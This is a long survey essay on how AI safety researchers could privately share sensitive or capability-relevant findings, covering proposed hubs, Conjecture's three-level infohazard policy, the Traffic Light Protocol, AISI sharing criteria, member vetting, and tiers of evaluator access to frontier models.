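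Comparing submissions is the fastest-growing part of the work, because each new one must be checked against a longer list. If the larger service received another 240 submissions in its second year, comparing them would take about 719 hours, up from 239 in the first. In 2022 a person would have had to do this, but a language model could now do most of it quickly if members were willing to let it read everything they submitted. Albert's plan includes AI tools that look for related work among members' papers. Such tools would save hours, but people would still have to decide whom to trust and whether a result is too dangerous to pass on.

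### Why members would stay away

Even a well-staffed hub would need submissions, and large organisations have little reason to send them. Their researchers can discuss a sensitive result with colleagues, who are already bound by the same contracts and probably understand it better than outsiders would. Sharing it outside requires legal review and may reveal something about future products to competitors. If a company is comfortable with a result reaching a mixed group of outsiders, it may be nearly comfortable with publishing it, which also brings recognition. These incentives probably explain porby's forecast about large organisations, but porby did not report any company's reasons.

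Albert cites a finding that only 11% of articles on AI safety in 2023 had an author from a private company. The figure doesn't measure how much unpublished safety research companies do, and much of what they withhold may be too close to their products to share through any hub.

Independent researchers have more to gain, but only once other people have joined. The hub is useful to someone with a question if another member knows something relevant. If each of *n* members independently has a chance *p* of knowing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, an invented figure, 12 members give a chance of about 11%, and it takes about 70 to reach 50%. The first members would therefore get no useful answer to most of their questions, and some would stop asking before the hub grew large enough to help. Porby gave two reasons to expect that the hub would go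 unused, the lack of a critical mass of users and the time it demanded from organisers.

Members would also get little credit for what they shared. Leventov pointed out that academics, including PhD students, want to publish. A private submission may bring useful comments, but it gives the submitter nothing to show a funder or hiring committee unless the hub finds a way to vouch for unpublished work. None of the people porby asked is on record as giving this reason. It matters most for borderline findings, which a researcher could either share through the hub or publish, and may matter less for results the researcher would never have published.

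### Leventov's common space

Leventov was responding to growing secrecy, as OpenAI had joined MIRI in keeping the details of its work private. He feared that independent researchers would study outdated models or unknowingly repeat unpublished research. He proposed a private research space run by an AI safety lab, or preferably by several. An outside researcher would sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept limits on publishing and on working for competitors in exchange for access to the lab's private knowledge, but would have no salary or manager.

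In a reply to porby's post, Leventov described the space as something like a lab's internal notes, chat and shared files, opened to members. They could share research and have "mildly" infohazardous discussions, such as the pros and cons of different approaches to building very general AI. Unlike porby's hub, it would have no fine-grained permissions, so members could read each other's work and spot connections themselves.

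Coordinators would no longer have to handle the comparisons, the introductions or most of the replies, which removes much of the work in the estimate above. Leventov thought that a lab's main costs would be legal and technical support, and that in return it would get a larger research community that it didn't have to pay but couldn't direct. A US lab could also involve people abroad without waiting for their visas. However, every member could see everything, so a single careless or dishonest one could expose the whole collection, and the lab would have to choose members very carefully. People would probably post only what they were happy for every other member to read, which fits Leventov's word "mildly". The space would therefore suit the researcher with the obscure topic better than the one with the training trick.

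Leventov himself worried that few people might want to join a lab's space without joining the lab. He expected most academics to rule themselves out, and he thought that independent researchers were sometimes independent because they were less involved in the field or less able. Their contributions might not outweigh the added risk of a leak. He expected a consortium to ease both worries, since several labs would bring their own researchers into the space, and the labs could also agree on good practice for handling infohazards.

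He disagreed with porby's reading of the poll. He thought it mattered little that the hub solved no individual researcher's problem, because the problem was collective and lay in how the whole effort to develop AI without a catastrophe was organised. Porby agreed that the problem was collective but still doubted that people would use the hub. Both can be right, because everyone might gain if all the safety organisations shared their private work, while no organisation gains by joining first. Somebody then has to make joining worthwhile, such as a funder who pays for the early years or a few labs that commit to it together. Leventov's consortium takes the second approach, but it needed labs to lead it, and none is known to have offered.

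Leventov said he couldn't imagine his space going unused. He counted at least three people, including himself and porby, who had been frustrated enough to write well-received posts about the problem, and another safety researcher had told him privately that they had the same trouble. That is reasonable evidence that people noticed the gap, but agreeing with a post takes little effort. The people porby contacted also thought the idea might be useful, but none was keen to give up their own time for it.

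A later proposal, from a LessWrong user called pi rogers, removed the coordinators in a different way. It was for a copy of the Alignment Forum on which authors choose their own readers, using public-key encryption. Each participant publishes a public key, which others can use to lock a message, and keeps a matching private key, which unlocks it. The author's computer encrypts a post with the chosen readers' public keys before sending it, so the server stores only the encrypted version. Each reader's computer then unlocks the post with that reader's private key. Nobody running the site could read the posts, so authors wouldn't have to trust them with the contents.

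This would be a safer replacement for the shared documents researchers already pass around. It would not help someone who doesn't know whom to choose, which was the main difficulty in porby's cases. Pi rogers ended by asking "Should I build this?" and whether someone with more computer security experience should do it instead.

### Ethics Nexus

Albert's white paper of April 2025, which he drafted with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes a charity with paid staff. The charity would collect safety research from companies, universities and independent organisations, look for patterns and gaps, and send summaries back to members. Albert expected to start with foundation grants and later add membership contributions and income from services such as safety evaluation. He planned to have five employees and five to ten member organisations in the first year, then at least ten employees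 and 20 members in the second.

Ten employees together work about 17,000 hours a year, roughly nine times what the larger service in the estimate needs. Even allowing for fundraising, computer systems and writing summaries, Ethics Nexus would have had enough staff to handle coordination, but it would have needed money to pay them and members to serve.

Much of the plan is meant to give companies a reason to join. Research would fall into four tiers, from public to "protected", which would be mainly for leading AI companies. The tiers would be guidelines, and authors would keep a say over who reads their work. Staff could move a paper to a stricter tier if they thought the author's choice too dangerous, but would need the author's approval to move it to a looser one. A company could keep exclusive use of a result for 6 to 18 months before wider sharing, or contribute without revealing its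 name. Members who contributed more would see more research, and those who stopped contributing could drop a level or lose their membership.

These rules address some of the obstacles porby met. The delay protects a company's lead, and giving access in return for contributions discourages members from taking without giving. Albert also argued that companies have a shared interest in preventing a disaster at any one of them, because governments would respond with rules for the whole industry. They do, but a company that shares nothing benefits just as much when others prevent a disaster. The reward for contributing therefore has to be access to other members' research, and the shared space has none to offer at the start.

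Albert called this a cold-start problem. He proposed to begin with summaries on uncontroversial topics, recruit small institutes first, have respected outsiders check the security, and approach the leading companies once the charity had a reputation. This order is sensible, but the early summaries would have to draw on public or mildly sensitive work, which readers can get elsewhere, so they would do little to show the value of a private channel. Albert also foresaw that a company might submit false research to mislead its rivals. He proposed checking the quality of a result without seeing how the company had implemented it. That would be very difficult for much safety research, since checking an experiment usually requires its code, its data or the model.

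Ethics Nexus would also have done less than porby's hub for people without an institution. Its full members are organisations, and the general public joins only as observers, who receive cleaned-up summaries. The researcher with the training trick would count as an observer, with no obvious way to share it.

*An International Collaborative Hub for Advancing AI Safety*, a forum post announcing the plan, invited interested people and organisations to get in touch. There is no public sign that the charity ever took on staff or members.

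### Newer venues

No vetted space where people from different organisations can share unpublished alignment research seems to have opened by late 2026, though a secret one would be hard to detect. Several newer arrangements serve part of that purpose.

Some of them connect the leading companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its *Progress Update* says the next step is a trial with companies outside the forum, starting with other developers of advanced AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027. Its main tasks would be to set benchmarks for the companies' safety commitments and to help developers test models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch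 AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Neither task requires members to show each other unpublished research. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models for safety problems without keeping the test data.

Competition law may limit how far companies cooperate. In September 2026 six US companies signed a White House accord in which they voluntarily committed to safety measures, including regular meetings to agree on standards and best practices. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* explains why the meetings could be the most important part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that companies working together to pace AI development might in effect breach antitrust law, and that the government would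 need to issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. It is uncertain whether the accord will serve as that waiver. A shared research space that included rival companies would presumably need similar legal cover, but one for independent researchers alone might not.

Governments take part in other sharing arrangements. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK's AI Security Institute. This is close to the kind of exchange porby wanted, but it has only two parties. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a consortium on AI safety in 2024, which grew to about 280 members. The agency has since dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and given it six task groups, one of them on chemical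 and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency has published no records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders can't tell whether members share anything sensitive.

There has been more progress on reporting flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) stated that no infrastructure existed to distribute such findings responsibly. As a result, many people who found a flaw reported it to nobody, or told one developer and left out others with the same problem. In 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for filing these reports, developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). In August 2026 an alliance that includes NVIDIA announced plans for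 an exchange of security findings about AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). These projects are for flaws and attacks, so they wouldn't suit a researcher with a half-finished idea about alignment.

The service most like porby's guides is Third Opinion, which its founders describe in *Launching Third Opinion*. It takes confidential questions from people who want to know whether something has crossed a threshold of concern. Its staff help word each question and, with the person's consent, put it to experts chosen for that case. The service is free, and the person can stay on the anonymous submission platform throughout. Somebody worried about the training trick might get useful advice this way. But the service is designed to answer concerns, while porby's other independent researcher needed a guide who had read other people's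 unpublished work and could tell whether someone was already working on the project.

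## Labelling information and limiting who knows it

Porby and Albert both wanted to sort submissions by sensitivity and let fewer people read the riskier ones, but neither got as far as setting rules that anyone had to follow. Conjecture did, and in July 2022 it published its staff infohazard policy, which is probably the fullest public example. The company expected some of its alignment research to reveal ways of making AI systems more capable, and it wanted to keep those from spreading. It published the policy partly so that outsiders could hold it to the rules, and partly because two organisations with similar rules can talk to each other more freely.

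### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture labelled each internal project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a list could know about a secret project. Private information was limited to one or more groups, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and one other research organisation. Public information could be shared with anyone.

The labels apply to whole projects or code repositories where possible, because ideas are hard to track and one secret is easier to remember than a hundred. As a result, some harmless material becomes secret because it belongs to a secret project. Conjecture told staff to use the private level sparingly, since its boundaries are unclear and nobody has time to record every conversation with a friendly organisation. But it kept the level because it didn't think it could collaborate without it.

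Each secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document, which lists who knows about it and what they may tell others. One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to every project and settles doubtful cases. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, and his co-founders Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black were next in line. Conjecture also wanted whoever ran the company to know everything it was working on and everything it was deliberately leaving alone. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version on Conjecture's website, sets the succession by job, from the chief executive down to the research leads, so that it doesn't need rewriting when someone leaves.

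Everyone else is told only what they need to know. Staff may say that they work on something secret but nothing more, and ideally nobody outside a project knows that it exists. If somebody asks directly, staff should admit that they follow a policy of hiding some things, and explain why. But Conjecture's informal advice was usually to talk about other work and avoid implying that there were any infohazards, which is hard to do while admitting to such a policy.

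### One finding, from discovery to release

Suppose the training trick from porby's story had turned up during a public interpretability project at Conjecture. In a similar example written for its staff, Conjecture advised them to talk privately to the project lead or the coordinator, and to assume an idea was risky until somebody knew otherwise. The researcher would then ask for a secret project to test the trick. Anyone may ask for one, and the coordinator has to agree unless he can show that the case is too complicated to accept at once. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start out secret.

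The coordinator and the project lead work out what the project covers, what has already been written down, who knows about it and who should. Suppose they settle on six people, including the coordinator. They write the access document and move the notes and code into a folder that only those six can open. From then on, the six should talk about the trick rather than write about it where possible, because written messages leave copies, often without anyone noticing. Conjecture specifically warned about Google Docs, which keep deleted passages in their editing history.

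The six will need something to tell colleagues who ask what they are doing. They can agree on a harmless description, such as that they are studying how small networks learn, and write it into the access document. Conjecture called this whitelisting. Everyone who knows the secret must agree to the description, and even the coordinator can't go beyond it. A whitelisted statement still counts as private, so nobody may post it on a forum. One commenter on Conjecture's post suggested that staff should also rehearse approved answers, since someone who improvises may reveal more than they intended.

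Suppose one of the six then has coffee with a researcher from elsewhere who has just had a similar idea, and they may not get another good chance to compare notes. Conjecture also used this example, and said that the time pressure changes nothing. The employee can ask how far the other researcher has got but can't discuss the project. To bring the other researcher in, the employee must first talk to the project lead and then give all the members a chance to object. The coordinator decides if anyone objects. He can also refuse when nobody does, but should do so only if he knows something that the others don't.

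Some months later, tests suggest that the trick helps only very small networks, and the team wants to show it to another lab. This means moving the project from secret to private. The rules for changing levels are strict in one direction:

| Change | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
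| Public to private | Conjecture advised against this change, since anything that needs hiding again should probably be secret |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead, once the person proposing it has made the case |

Before sharing information with anyone at the other lab, an employee checks whether somebody there already knows it, and explains why it is sensitive and which groups have it. After sharing it, the employee lets colleagues know. The other lab's coordinator gets access to the project. The two labs also choose at least one person they both trust to decide about publication.

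The team would need outsiders' approval to publish the trick. When Conjecture published the policy, it was considering four well-known alignment researchers for this role, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and was still asking people. Conjecture's other version of the policy keeps the requirement but names nobody. There is no public record of such a review taking place.

If the tests had instead shown that the trick worked on large networks, the coordinator could have made the project secret again, even though the other lab had already heard about it. He would have had to contact everyone who knew, where feasible, ask them to read the policy, and add their names to the list. Conjecture advised care when making a project secret again, because trying to hide something often draws attention to it. People who leave a project stay on a separate list, because they still know the secret.

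### Leaks, mistakes and strain

Conjecture's nondisclosure agreements with its staff repeat the policy's rules. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules, including a senior manager, is fired immediately. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who know the secret can see how he decided. If the coordinator is under suspicion, the next person in line judges the case and may bring in outsiders.

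Conjecture treated accidental leaks differently. It expected some, because few people have experience of keeping much of their working life private. An employee who lets something slip should tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the listeners. This is sensible, because asking the listeners to keep quiet may draw their attention to something they hadn't noticed. Conjecture promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was particularly egregious, and to be more lenient in the first few months. A coordinator can only contain the leaks he hears about, so this promise probably protects secrecy better than the threat of dismissal.

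Every quarter the whole company was to discuss the policy, and project leads were to check that their access documents were up to date. Without this check the documents would soon become unreliable, as people join projects, leave them and talk to each other.

The policy's notes for staff also discuss loneliness. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants whose friends were mainly their colleagues, and they often talked about work. The company thought that people who felt stressed or isolated were more likely to reveal secrets, especially if their main project was secret or had run for a long time, or if their closest friends were outside the group that knew the secret. It suggested also giving people some work that wasn't secret, or adding a trusted friend to the group who would know only the outline, but it didn't guarantee either. It also thought that by default it shouldn't employ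 people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

### How a secret's safety depends on group size

Adding a friend for support makes a secret group larger, and Conjecture's main reason for the whole system was that "trust does not scale". If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and their behaviour is independent, then the chance that all of them keep it is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Conjecture gave the results for 30 people, and the same formula gives those for a group of six:

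| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 6 keep it | All 30 keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 74% |
| 95% | 74% | 21% |
| 90% | 53% | 4% |

A secret shared with six people who are each 95% reliable is about as safe as one shared with 30 people who are each 99% reliable. The best argument for need-to-know rules is that cutting a list from 30 names to six is much easier than making everyone on it five times less likely to talk.

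Dividing a company into small groups protects each secret, but it doesn't reduce the chance that something leaks. Suppose that 25 people work on five secret projects, five to a project, and a coordinator knows about all of them. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, each secret has a 74% chance of being kept, because only six people know it. If all 26 people knew everything, that chance would be 26%. But in both cases, the chance that nothing leaks is 26%. One mistake by the coordinator could also expose all five projects.

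Nobody has measured *p* for safety researchers, and Conjecture offered its percentages only as illustrations. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because leaks often have a common cause, such as a shared folder with the wrong permissions or a habit of gossip in the office. If these are the main causes, people in a group tend to fail together, and the chance of no leak is higher than *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. In the extreme case, where everybody keeps the secret or everybody leaks it, the chance of no leak stays at 95% however large the group is.

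Other things lower the true chance. Organisations usually tell their most reliable people first, so *p* is likely to fall as the list grows. If six people at 95% admit 24 more at 90%, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is about 6%, compared with 21% if the newcomers were as reliable as the first six. Conjecture also acknowledged that secrets are harder to keep for ten years than for a month. If 95% is the chance for a single year, a group of six has only a 21% chance of keeping a secret for five years. A private channel that keeps material indefinitely will therefore probably leak some of it eventually, and for many findings it would be better to aim for a delay.

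### Slow decisions and one person who knows everything

A commenter on Conjecture's post who worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, found the policy thoughtful but worried it would be slow. Because getting everyone's consent takes time, the commenter preferred that one person own each decision, perhaps with a veto for a group of members. Outside reviewers are slower still, and Lightcone staff often assumed that any outsider would be too slow for them. The commenter therefore suggested asking reviewers to promise an answer within a set time, such as a month.

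Another reader noticed that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it becomes to make it less secret, and called this a minor bug. It may be worse, because the chance that everyone consents to a release falls with each added person, just as the chance of keeping a secret does. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, six people will all agree about half the time, and 30 people about 4% of the time. Since one person can start a secret project and any one member can keep it secret, projects will tend to accumulate at the strictest level. That is defensible when a leak could be catastrophic, but it also keeps outsiders from learning what failed, as happened with MIRI.

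The Lightcone commenter also proposed deadlines for the coordinator:

- Answer a question about sharing private information on the same day, ideally within three hours.
- Decide within two days whether somebody can join a secret project.
- Give a view within five working days on changing a project's level, and begin any change within two weeks of the request.

Otherwise, the commenter predicted, a team's project would one day take two months longer than necessary because the coordinator was too busy to say who could see it. These figures are one person's guess at what is reasonable, but a shared channel could easily adopt similar ones and check whether its coordinator meets them.

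The same commenter thought that at least two people should know all the secrets, because strategic decisions are very difficult to make when there is nobody to discuss them with. A stronger reason is that employees who see only their own project can't tell whether the company's work as a whole is speeding up capabilities. At Conjecture the only person who could tell was the chief executive, who also had to raise money from investors and would judge whether an employee had leaked deliberately. The policy gives employees no way to raise a worry about a secret project with somebody outside the company. A channel shared by several organisations would need either a coordinator independent of all of them or more than one coordinator.

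### What the policy leaves out

Conjecture limited the policy to information that directly advances AI capabilities, and said it would explicitly extend the scope if it ever wanted to hide other kinds. The policy would therefore not cover a jailbreak, a set of test questions or another company's release date unless the information also helped someone build more powerful systems. Items like these would make up a large share of what a private channel for safety research carries. The three levels could easily be applied to them, but the rules about who decides would need to change. For example, a company whose model has a flaw should presumably have some say in when the flaw becomes public, whereas nobody has that right over a general training trick.

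Conjecture also wrote the policy to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones, and left protection against spies to later work. It kept its storage procedures out of the published version. Need-to-know rules give some protection against spies, because an intruder or a dishonest employee can take only what one person can see. The access documents reduce that protection, since anyone who obtains one learns whom to target. Conjecture accepted this as a minor hazard, which it probably is for a company with a few dozen staff.

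The hardest question is what counts as hazardous, and staff have little more than five examples and their own judgement to answer it. A project should start secret if it "could conceivably" advance capabilities, which covers much of machine-learning research. But in another of Conjecture's examples, an employee who thinks an experiment would help alignment and has a very small chance of boosting capabilities may discuss the idea without treating it as secret. Two careful people could use these passages to reach opposite decisions about the same experiment. The policy gives them someone to ask, but it doesn't help two organisations agree, because each has its own coordinator with private standards.

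Outside the company, Conjecture relied mostly on the threat to a leaker's reputation to deter leaks. Keeping a list of the people who know the information makes this threat somewhat more effective, because after a leak the coordinator knows whom to question. The threat is still weak when the list is long, or when the person who receives the leak uses the information without mentioning it.

### What became of the policy

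Vanessa Kosoy had asked for rules like these in *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, a September 2020 post listed on LessWrong's *information hazards* page. Kosoy later commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would copy the policy or publish their own.

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published four months after its infohazard policy, reported that many people and organisations had praised the policy. None had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The retrospective doesn't explain why, but an organisation that went first, like the first members of porby's hub, would have taken on the burdens straight away and gained little until others joined.

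The policy was binding on all Conjecture's employees, but there is almost no evidence about how well it worked. A commenter on Conjecture's post had asked for a follow-up after six months, but noted that the company might struggle to give one without leaking something. The retrospective does not report how many projects were secret, how often anyone changed a level or whether anything leaked. Conjecture decided to publish its other research faster and with less polish, because it had concluded that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of useful knowledge.

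In March 2026 Leahy announced that "the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close", in the words of the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, and that he was joining the campaign group ControlAI. Conjecture had named successors for the coordinator, but its policy has no rule for what happens to the company's secrets if it closes. Someone would have to keep the access documents, tell former employees what they can now discuss, and decide whether any of the material is safe to release. A shared channel run by volunteers could easily close too, so its members should decide at the start what would happen to its secrets.

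### The Traffic Light Protocol

Computer security teams have shared sensitive information between organisations for decades, and they use much lighter rules. A British government agency devised the Traffic Light Protocol in the early 2000s. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association known as FIRST, now maintains the standard. According to FIRST (2022), its purpose is to help people share potentially sensitive information more widely, and version 2.0 took effect in August 2022. The US cybersecurity agency adopted that version on 1 November 2022, as CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* records. The sender marks each message with one of four labels:

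- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows recipients to share it within their own organisation and with its clients, if those people need to know. A stricter form leaves out the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** allows sharing with anyone.

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* rules, the source chooses the label and can add further sharing restrictions, which recipients must respect. The source must also make sure that recipients understand the label. A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission.

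The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is much quicker to use than Conjecture's procedure. Nobody has to convene the members, consult outsiders or keep a list, and because each message is labelled, the recipient knows the limits without having read a policy first. Two organisations that have never worked together can start using it the same day. Its main weakness is that, without a list, the source may not know who had the information after a leak. TLP:GREEN also has the same unclear boundary as Conjecture's private level, since people can disagree about who belongs to "the community".

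Security teams usually share information that recipients need to defend themselves, such as the details of an attack. A safety finding that also speeds up capabilities is different because a recipient can do harm just by using it. If an engineer at an AI company received the training trick under TLP:AMBER, the engineer could tell colleagues who needed to know, and they could all use it to train a more powerful model without breaking any sharing rule. Members of a safety channel would have to agree separately on what recipients may do with a finding. The source may also be the wrong person to choose the label. A security analyst generally knows how harmful a leaked attack report would be, whereas porby's independent researcher wanted to talk to somebody partly to find out how harmful a leak would be.

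### Sorting by content

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes two questions for deciding what the British and American AI safety institutes should pass on to others in their international network. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, and the British and American ones know more than the others because they work in the same jurisdictions as leading AI companies. Once they have established that sharing something would be useful, they would ask whether it includes potentially sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance capabilities research or increase risks to national security.

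If the answer to both questions is no, the institute should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institute should not share the information with the network for now, but might share it with one trusted ally. All other cases fall into a "gray area", where the institute decides case by case. Thurnherr put standards for evaluating models, software for running tests and definitions of an AI incident in the safe category. Model weights, reports of cyber attacks on AI companies and access to unreleased models went into the most restricted category.

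These questions apply to confidences as well as capabilities, so they cover more than Conjecture's policy does. Under the scheme, results from testing a model before its release are restricted until the release and fall in the gray area afterwards, when rivals and foreign governments have less to gain from them. The level of detail matters too, since a general report of a cyber attack may be shareable when a full account of the weakness isn't. Conjecture's levels change only when somebody asks for a change, so a channel could give each label a date on which the coordinator must review it.

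The scheme helps least with the material a private research channel would mostly handle. Thurnherr put preliminary safety research and detailed evaluation methods in the gray area, because the methods that draw out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it. Researchers who apply the questions to that material will therefore often get the answer "unclear" and be told to use their judgement. Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were too broad and proposed splitting them more finely, which would reduce unclear cases. The scheme does give a definite answer for the training trick. The trick would clearly advance capabilities, so an institute would keep it from the network and perhaps tell one ally.

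Thurnherr also gave two reasons for caution unrelated to leaks. Institutes that share everything may all pursue the same approach, when it would be better for several to test a result separately. And a plan that an institute has already shared with many partners is harder to change.

### Respecting other people's secrets

Labels and sorting questions work only if the recipient respects them, and a recipient may believe a label is mistaken. AI safety researchers disagree strongly about what is dangerous, so an idea that one researcher considers too dangerous to share may seem obvious or wrong to another. The second researcher may then feel free to repeat it, or to write a public post explaining why it doesn't matter. If everybody did this, people would confide only in those who shared their views.

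In a December 2023 LessWrong post, *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis proposed a norm to prevent this. Under the norm, a listener should keep a finding private if the researcher who shared it thinks its spread would be harmful, even if the listener finds the worry ridiculous.

Taken literally, this norm would let anyone silence anyone else. Ruthenis imagined a stranger in the street declaring that birds are an exfohazard, after which the listener could never mention birds again. The norm therefore exempts anything people didn't learn solely from being told by other alignment researchers. Someone who already knew about the finding, or who later discovers it through their own research, can still discuss it. As a result, confiding in someone doesn't make them any more likely to spread the information.

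One reader objected that the norm would require people to stay silent about Alice's research if an unrelated person, Bob, thought it dangerous. Ruthenis had intended only the view of the person who shared the information to count. A commenter then stated more exactly that anyone told something by a person who considers it dangerous must not tell others until the date they would have known it without being told by such a person. Someone who would have worked the idea out alone in a week has to keep quiet for only a week.

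This version is elegant but hard to apply, because people are poor judges of what they would have discovered on their own, and the person judging is the listener who wants to talk. Ruthenis also warned that hearing a secret may half-consciously steer a researcher towards the same result, which they then take to be their own discovery. Nor does the norm prevent a listener from using the information in their own work without telling anyone. Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if people wrote a dated note of what they already knew before reading a submission, though few would remember to do so before an informal conversation.

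Another commenter called the norm good but fairly standard, since people already keep secrets when asked. The reply was that a dangerous fact, unlike a personal secret, seems to belong to nobody, so a listener who disagrees about the danger may feel no obligation to keep it quiet. Conjecture's employees had signed an agreement and could lose their jobs, so it mattered little whether they agreed with a label. The norm is for people with no contract between them, and the only penalty for breaking it is that the speaker may not confide in that listener again.

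## Admitting members and binding them

Ruthenis's norm works between people who already confide in each other. If a channel is open to strangers, the people running it have to vet them, which means checking people or organisations before giving them access. They also need a stronger way to bind new members than the threat of sharing no more secrets with them. Nobody has measured how well any kind of vetting works for safety research, so they have to choose based on what each kind can detect.

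### Choosing members

Most private sharing in the field already depends on people knowing each other. Someone who has worked with a researcher for two years knows whether they gossip, whether they admit mistakes, and what they do when a colleague asks them to drop a subject. Background checks don't measure those things. But people overrate their friends, and friends tend to agree about which findings are dangerous, so a group chosen this way may share the same blind spots. Choosing members this way also leaves out the isolated researcher porby had in mind.

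A channel that admits people by employer can rely on the employer, which has confirmed each person's identity, holds a signed contract with them, and can dismiss anyone who leaks. One agreement with an organisation could admit 50 people. But the channel's organisers would know very little about each of them, and the members' first duty would be to a company that might want to use what they read. This approach would also exclude independent researchers.

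A sponsor is an existing member who vouches for a newcomer. Sponsorship lets a channel admit people the coordinator doesn't know personally, makes someone answerable for each choice, and can reveal a bad reputation that isn't on any public record. It becomes less reliable as the channel grows, because later members vouch for people the founders have never met. A channel could take away a sponsor's access if the newcomer leaks. That would make sponsors more careful, but it would also give them a reason to hide a leak.

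Formal checks cover identity, work history, references and sometimes criminal records or finances. OpenAI, for example, checks cybersecurity researchers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme before letting them use more permissive versions of its models. Such checks catch impostors and people who hide who they work for, but miss people with clean records who later do something wrong. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the systems the company uses to train its models, and Google had presumably checked that person before hiring them.

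If few applicants are dangerous, most of the people a check rejects will be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people apply and four of them would misuse what they read. A check that stops three of the four and wrongly rejects one in ten of the others would turn away about 23 people, 20 of them honest. It would still cut the share of untrustworthy members from 2% to about 0.6%, which may well be worth it. The honest people who fail would probably be those without references or a steady job, who have the fewest other places to go.

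Some of this difficulty disappears if a channel vets only its readers. Porby's hub would have let anyone submit a finding while restricting who could see it. The researcher with the training trick could then get advice without being vetted, since in that exchange only the reader has to be trustworthy. Newcomers could also earn reading access gradually by submitting work that existing members find careful.

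Even perfect vetting of members can't control what happens to copies of the material they receive. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model it was still developing, to outside researchers it had approved, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

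### How much access to give

Membership doesn't have to mean seeing everything. The most detailed work on partial access concerns outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things a company can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels:

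| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its answers and written reasoning, including versions without safety training | The standing instructions it runs under, which risky topics its training data covered, and its safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train it further on their own data, and see how likely it thought each possible next word | Also how the company ran its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
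| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The first two levels come with at least 20 working days and the third with more. In practice, evaluators often get much less, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within reach, but knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full internal access on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so companies may have privately granted more access than they found.

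Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger, but it also gives them more to leak. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities at AL2. The paper's remedies come mostly from other industries and include accounts that switch off automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, logs of who opened what, reading rooms on company premises, staff screening, and non-disclosure agreements.

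Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts and held three online workshops between October and December 2025, with participants from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and the security industry. They rated how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft of the model, and judged the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous. They rated asking the model questions and seeing its test results lowest overall, though no type of access was free of risk.

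Stolen login details and access that continues after it is needed made every other risk worse. To limit unneeded access, the paper recommends credentials that expire automatically, regular checks on who still needs access, contracts with an end date, and a checklist for when someone leaves. These controls are cheap, and even a small research channel could adopt all of them. The paper also rates accidental exposure of test results, which a safety channel would carry, as a high risk.

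More broadly, RUSI recommends that companies and evaluators agree on common terms for levels of access, develop shared standards for granting and revoking it, and update the risk ratings as incidents occur. The ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls indicative, and nobody has tested whether the controls reduce leaks. The paper covers only closed models. Google supported the project.

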